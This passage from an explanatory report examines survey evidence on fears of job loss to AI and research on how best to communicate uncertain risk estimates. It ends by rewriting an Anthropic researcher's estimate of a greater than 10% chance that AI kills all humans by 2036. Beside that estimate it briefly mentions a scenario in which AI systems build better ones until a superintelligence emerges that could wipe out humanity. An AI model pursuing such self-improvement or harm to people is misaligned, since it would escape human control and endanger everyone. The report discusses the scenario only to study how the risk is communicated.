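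Hartley and colleagues found no significant effect of AI on vacancies or layoffs and conclude that workers' fears are not borne out. However, their layoff estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference in risk as large as the one workers perceive. Workers in the more exposed half of occupations put their risk of job loss at 21% on average, compared with 16% in the less exposed half. When the researchers compared occupations whose predicted use of AI differed by ten percentage points, they could rule out only increases of more than about 0.37 points in the share of workers who become unemployed each month. An increase of 0.37 points a month would add up to about 8.5% of workers over two years, which is larger than the five-point gap between the two groups' estimates.

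The results for vacancies also depend on how researchers measure exposure to AI. Using their preferred measure, Hartley and colleagues found that postings were 2.7% lower for every ten points of predicted AI use, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a measure from Anthropic, the fall was 11% and statistically significant. They distrust the second result because Anthropic's measure relies on how people actually use AI, and companies that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI more.

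Timing is a bigger problem for the claim that the fears were wrong. The layoff data end in November 2025, while the workers surveyed in March 2026 were asked about the period to March 2028. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers have correctly predicted future losses.

### Where workers' fears come from

Hartley and colleagues think workers learn to fear AI by using it. Among people who used it at work, ten more hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of losing their job, even among workers with similar occupations and backgrounds. The more fearful half were more likely to use AI for programming (17% against 13%) and less likely to use it for writing (34% against 49%). AI may seem only a convenience to a manager who uses it to draft emails, but a programmer sees it write working code, which is a central part of the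 job.

Using AI may itself make workers fear for their jobs, even if they have heard no forecast, but the evidence for this is correlational. People who already fear for their jobs may use AI more to keep up, and struggling employers may both threaten jobs and demand more use of AI. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that using AI causes the fear. In this experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age, a randomly chosen group used generative AI. Using it did not raise their sense of risk, and it made them more positive about the technology.

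The two findings could both be true, because a short online task is very different from months of watching AI do one's job, and AI in 2024 was much less capable than it is now. Haslberger and colleagues also found that the people who had used AI became more supportive of progressive social policy although they felt no more at risk, so fear for one's own job is evidently not the only reason to want a stronger safety net.

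### Nearly six in ten Britons

In April 2026, the polling company Opinium asked 2,000 people in Britain how likely it was that "AI will eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" within five years. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports that 56% thought this likely (17% very likely and 39% fairly likely), 24% thought it unlikely and 21% didn't know. Employers' answers were similar to the public's, and a slightly higher share of students (63%) thought it likely.

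King's College London presented this result as agreement with Amodei's 2025 prediction, but the question did not mention him, and many respondents may never have heard of the prediction. The question also asked what AI "will" do, whereas Amodei had said "could". The five-year period it asked about ends in April 2031, almost a year after the latest date in his original forecast.

People may agree with a job-loss forecast without having thought about the number in it. Someone who expects AI to destroy many jobs might call the forecast fairly likely whether it said a quarter, half or three-quarters of the jobs would go. Pollsters could test this by showing randomly chosen groups forecasts with different shares. Losing three-quarters of the jobs includes losing half of them, so fewer people should agree as the share rises. If agreement hardly changed, people would be responding to the idea of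 heavy job losses and ignoring the size.

Another question in the same survey provides a rough check on the 56% who thought a loss of half was likely within five years. When people chose the share of entry-level roles that AI would replace within three years, 44% chose more than a quarter and only 15% chose more than half. At a steady pace, losing half of jobs in five years would mean losing 30% in three, so the 56% is better compared with the 44% than with the 15%. The comparison is approximate because the three-year question covered entry-level jobs of every kind, but it suggests that at least some people had a consistent picture of the scale of the losses.

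In the survey, 57% believed that AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates. Only 25% thought it likely that AI would eliminate about 90 million jobs worldwide but create nearly twice as many, and 47% thought it unlikely. King's College London based that second statement on a World Economic Forum forecast. People didn't simply agree with whatever the survey put to them, but they may have judged both statements by whether the news was good or bad.

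Participants in the survey by Battiston and colleagues knew little about the subject, even though they could earn money for correct answers. About 12% guessed the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country to within five, and most guessed too high. When asked how systems such as ChatGPT work, 24% chose the correct answer, prediction, from three options, and random guessing would have produced a higher share. These results give little reason to think that people compare a forecast with statistics before accepting it, though they can have sensible worries about their jobs without knowing either fact.

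In Britain, 69% of workers worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, while 38% worried that AI would replace their own job and 55% did not. Some of the difference may be wishful thinking. It can also be reasonable, because most workers aren't in entry-level office jobs, and a person can fear a recession without expecting to lose their own job.

### Choosing a subject or a career

In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), 30% of 1,000 British university students said they would choose a different degree subject given the growth of AI, and 12% said they wouldn't go to university at all. These students had already enrolled, so their answers had no practical consequences. Applications and enrolments by subject would be better evidence of how AI affects students' choices.

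Among parents with children aged 11 to 29, 29% said they had encouraged a child to consider a career that AI was less likely to affect, and 30% had encouraged a child to learn to use AI tools. Another question found that 16% had discouraged a career or subject because AI might replace it. The survey didn't establish how many of the children followed the advice.

A published forecast is only one possible reason for such advice. In Britain, 48% of the public knew that advertised entry-level vacancies had fallen since 2022, and families may have seen older children struggle to find work. When asked why vacancies had fallen, 10% of the public and 19% of students named AI as the main cause. A student who switches from accounting to nursing might be reacting to Amodei's warning, a sister's trouble finding work, or a chatbot that can do the coursework.

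## Ways of stating an uncertain estimate

Someone with an uncertain estimate of what AI will do can put it in words, give a number or a range, attach a condition, or decline to give a likelihood. No study seems to have compared these choices for AI. The evidence comes from medicine, climate reports, natural hazards, intelligence work and official statistics, so applying it to AI requires some guesswork.

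### Words alone

Doctors often describe risks in words because they expect patients to struggle with numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 24 studies that asked laypeople to turn such words into percentages. The averages below combine several studies, and the ranges come from the four studies that reported individual answers.

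| Word | Average meaning | Lowest and highest individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0% and 80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0% and 85% |
| Common | 59% | 10% and 100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 20% and 100% |

In the European Commission's guidelines for medicine leaflets, "rare" means that a side effect occurs in 0.01% to 0.1% of patients. The average reader overestimates the risk of side effects described this way at least a hundredfold.

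If AI experts used words instead of numbers, a superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 0.38% and a specialist who puts it at 3% could both honestly call it "unlikely". Listeners wouldn't learn that the two disagree, and those who took the word to mean 18% would overestimate the first figure about 47-fold and the second sixfold.

The probability people take a word to mean also depends on the event. People in the health studies gave "rare" a slightly lower percentage when the side effect was severe. But *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes research in which "a good chance" of being assaulted sounded more probable than "a good chance" of rain. It's hard to say whether people would take a word to mean a higher or lower probability if the event were the death of everyone.

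Some organisations try to solve the problem by defining the words they use for probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the words this way. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers' interpretations matched the official definitions poorly, and showing people the definitions helped only slightly. Readers tended to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones.

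Official definitions of probability terms also differ between organisations. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several scales. An outcome with a 95% probability is "likely" on the IPCC's scale, where the term covers 66% to 100%, but EFSA and NATO stop using "likely" at 90%. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested US intelligence guidelines on 924 people. In those guidelines, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, while the IPCC's "very unlikely" ends at 10%. An intelligence analyst could therefore call a 15% chance of extinction "very unlikely", but a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale could not.

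### Words with numbers

Adding a number to a word such as "common" reduces the confusion but doesn't remove it. Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, asked 141 Dutch cancer patients and survivors to imagine considering chemotherapy for colon cancer. Half, chosen at random, read that side effects were "common" or "very common". The others read the same words followed by a number. Everyone then estimated their own chance of each side effect.

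| Description | Average estimate from the word alone | Average estimate from the word and number |
|---|---|---|
| Common (10 out of 100) | 67.5% | 33.6% |
| Very common (40 out of 100) | 74.9% | 53.7% |

People who saw only words barely distinguished between two risks, although one was four times as high as the other. Those who saw numbers told them apart better but still gave estimates well above the stated figures. Their high estimates may have been reasonable, since more than half of the participants had been through chemotherapy and might have expected to do worse than average.

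The experiment had no group that saw numbers alone, so it can't show whether the words helped. Patients don't seem to need words for comfort. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words.

### Ranges

A single figure can sound more exact than the speaker intends, but many experts fear that giving a range would make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this fear is exaggerated. The paper reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

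In the first experiment, people read an official figure for unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw either a range or a note with the words "some uncertainty" and that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while adding the vague note lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number, but the vague note lowered that trust by 0.21 standard deviations.

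BBC readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than readers who saw no range, but they didn't trust it significantly less. A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that admitting uncertainty without quantifying it lowered trust more than giving a range did.

In the third experiment, a range with no central figure reduced trust in the number, so people may trust "10%, perhaps 3 to 30%" more than "3 to 30%". In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Listeners might therefore think "1 to 60%" is about as uncertain as "8 to 12%", unless the speaker also explains that the first range is very wide.

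These findings apply more directly to job forecasts than to extinction estimates, because several of the experiments used unemployment figures. The economists forecast 5.0% unemployment in 2030, with a 10% chance that it exceeds 7.8%, which would fit the tested format well. Dario Amodei gave a range of possible unemployment rates, "10 to 20%", but no probability that the true rate would fall inside it.

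A range around a probability of extinction is harder to interpret than one around the British unemployment figure, which had a true value that statisticians had measured imperfectly. A subjective probability is itself a statement of uncertainty. A range around it can usefully show how far new evidence might change the speaker's estimate. Someone who says 10% now, but expects a planned test of AI to change that to either 1% or 37%, could give a range of 1% to 37%.

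Ranges may also make people more worried. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* reports a few medical studies in which ranges had this effect on patients, although they hardly changed how large the risk seemed.

### Credibility after the outcome

Speakers may also care how people will judge them later. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people about a volcanic eruption. Each participant read a volcanologist's estimate of the chance that lava would travel 3.5 kilometres, worded in one of four ways: "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness, then learned that the lava had gone that far and rated both again.

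The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, least when giving only the number and most when giving only the word. Putting "unlikely" before the number cost significantly more credibility than giving the number alone. In a second experiment, about floods and forest fires, "unlikely" again reduced credibility more than "20%" or "10–30%". A third experiment found no significant difference between a single figure, a narrow range and a wide range. The wording had little effect on what people said they would do, such as evacuating a city or paying for insurance.

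Jenkins and colleagues think that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so people feel misled when it happens. A number has less of this effect. If they are right, an expert who gives a 10% chance of a serious but survivable AI disaster will keep more credibility after the disaster than one who called it unlikely.

Evan Hubinger is more likely to face the opposite situation, in which AI has not killed everyone by September 2036. These experiments didn't test low-probability events that fail to happen. Jenkins (2018) proposes that people judge speakers by whether the outcome matches the one their wording emphasizes, and notes that numbers tend to emphasize the event happening. If so, "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" would look wrong in 2036 and "AI is unlikely to kill everyone" would look right, even though the same person could honestly have said either.

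*Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, offers some evidence against this worry. When an event described as "likely" didn't happen, the format of the estimate made no difference to how people judged the speaker. This finding may not apply to a 10% chance of extinction, because a 10% chance is not "likely" and people may remember a warning about extinction far longer than a forecast about lava.

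It would be a mistake to dismiss Hubinger because humanity survived, since his wording allows for a chance of survival close to 90%. A speaker whose best guess is 10% could make this mistake less likely by stating both probabilities at the start: "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, and a 90% chance that it doesn't". Nobody seems to have tested whether listeners would remember the 90% ten years later.

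### Conditions and comparisons

A conditional forecast separates how dangerous a technology would be from how likely people are to build it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". A person could agree and still think extinction unlikely because they expect governments to prevent anyone from building it.

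Conditional estimates can also show what a policy might achieve. If someone puts the risk at 12% without an international treaty and 4% with one, their estimate depends heavily on the treaty. The treaty itself may not account for the whole 8-point difference, because a world that agrees on one may also be more careful in other ways.

A speaker can strongly influence the number people hear by choosing the condition. The expert panel, for example, gave 2% for slow AI progress and 10% for rapid progress. A fair speaker would give at least two conditions and say how likely each one is.

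Comparisons with familiar risks can make a number easier to grasp, but the choice of comparison can also change how serious the risk seems. A 10% chance of extinction is slightly lower than the chance of tossing three heads in a row (12.5%), which sounds harmless. Spread evenly over ten years, it is about 1 in 95 a year. Mellers and colleagues put an American's annual risk of dying in a terrorist attack at 1 in 3.5 million, based on deaths from 1970 to 2007, which makes the extinction risk about 37,000 times as high. Both comparisons are accurate, but the second may make a personal judgement seem more authoritative by setting it beside a figure based on recorded deaths.

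The guide for writers of medical decision aids recommends showing a patient's chance of dying from a disease over the next ten years beside the chance of dying from other major causes and from all causes combined. Writers can do the same for extinction from AI, because a 10% chance that everyone dies is also a 10% chance for each person. If a man in his sixties has a 10% chance of dying from something else within ten years, adding an independent 10% risk of extinction raises his total to 19%. For a child whose other risks come to 0.2%, the total rises to 10.2%. The same estimate therefore looks like a near doubling of risk to one listener and about a fiftyfold increase to another, and neither comparison includes the loss of everyone else.

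Labels also affect how people respond to an estimate. The guide describes a study in which calling a test result "positive" or "abnormal" changed patients' perceptions and intentions more than the number alone did. Describing a risk as "a terrifying 10% chance" may have a similar effect, so listeners learn more about the speaker's own view if the presenter gives the number first and omits the adjective.

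### The case for giving no number

Some critics think nobody should put a percentage on extinction. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says 10%, most non-technical people assume it is an expert estimate. Gold, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* all object that such figures are guesswork.

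Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that most people inside AI companies who expect a catastrophe know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. Someone who fears an engineered virus, for example, needs to know how hard it is to make one, and training language models doesn't teach that.

Intelligence officials have long argued against putting precise numbers on uncertain estimates. Mellers and colleagues quote a 2007 statement from the US National Intelligence Council that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Some researchers who are very worried about AI also avoid numbers. Bensinger and colleagues write that laboratories are building technology "likely to cause human extinction", but don't give a numerical probability.

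The usual objection to vague words is that they hide disagreement and can lead to bad decisions. In 1961, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs to assess a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They thought it had about a 30% chance of success but told him it had "a fair chance". The assessment's author later said they had meant "not too good", but Kennedy apparently took the phrase more favourably. The invasion failed. It's impossible to know whether "30%" would have stopped him, but he would have known what his advisers believed.

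Mellers and colleagues also have evidence that precise numbers can contain information. They took more than 750,000 forecasts on world politics from over 1,700 people and rounded them to seven categories like those that US intelligence analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate. The average Brier score became 6.1% worse for superforecasters, but only 0.5% worse for untrained individuals.

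This evidence is weaker for extinction, because nobody can score forecasts of it. Distinguishing 10% from 11% is therefore probably pointless. But broad categories can hide much larger differences. The IPCC's scale would put both 3% and 0.38% under "very unlikely", although the first is about eight times the second.

The critics' main argument, that nobody knows enough to say "10%", would also rule out saying "likely", "unlikely" or "negligible". Big Technology calls the risk completely unquantifiable, but also calls it unwise to dismiss researchers' fears completely. The second claim is a rough judgement that the probability isn't close to zero.

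Gold's point about how the public hears an expert's number is harder to answer. A speaker could say that the figure is a personal judgement with no model or track record behind it. The experiments on official statistics suggest that this warning would lower trust in the number, which may be right in this case. Someone who can't choose between 0.1% and 30% can say so, which gives listeners more information than a single figure or silence.

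### Rewriting "over 10% within the next decade"

A better version of Hubinger's estimate can draw on this research, but each recommendation was developed for a different kind of problem.

| Recommendation | Where the evidence comes from | Why it might not work for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Give a number instead of only a word | Medicine, climate reports, intelligence | Many of those numbers come from data, so they deserve more trust |
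| Put the number before any word | An imagined volcanic eruption | Nobody could judge the speaker after an extinction |
| Give a range with a best guess | Official statistics and environmental data | Those ranges described facts that people could measure |
| Say what the percentage refers to | Medicine and weather forecasts | There is no group of similar worlds to count |
| Compare with other causes of death | Medicine | Extinction also kills everyone the listener knows |

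A rewrite also mustn't add anything that Hubinger didn't express. This version states what is known about the event, deadline, conditions, owner and firmness of the estimate:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans by September 2036. This is his personal estimate, not the company's. He considers the risk from present AI models low, but worries that AI systems will build better ones until superintelligence emerges. In his posts, he did not say what he assumed governments and companies would do, what his best guess was, or how firmly he held it.

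The rewrite uses "will" where Hubinger's post had "could", because he almost certainly meant "will". It doesn't call the estimate a rough guess or give it a range, since either would imply a level of confidence he didn't express. It mentions superintelligence because "AI" alone is too vague a name for the danger, a complaint Benthall (2026) makes about the whole debate in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. It leaves out how AI would kill everyone because Hubinger did not explain that, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

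An interviewer could get most of the missing information by asking the person giving the estimate three questions. What is your single best guess? Does it assume that companies and governments carry on as they are? What could happen in the next year that would halve or double it? The answer to the last question shows how firmly the person holds the estimate, without their having to put a number on their confidence.

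A headline can give the event, the deadline, the probability and whose estimate it is, as in "Anthropic researcher's personal estimate: over 10% chance AI kills everyone by 2036". The first paragraph can cover what the estimate is conditional on and how firm it is, which in this case means reporting that the researcher stated neither.
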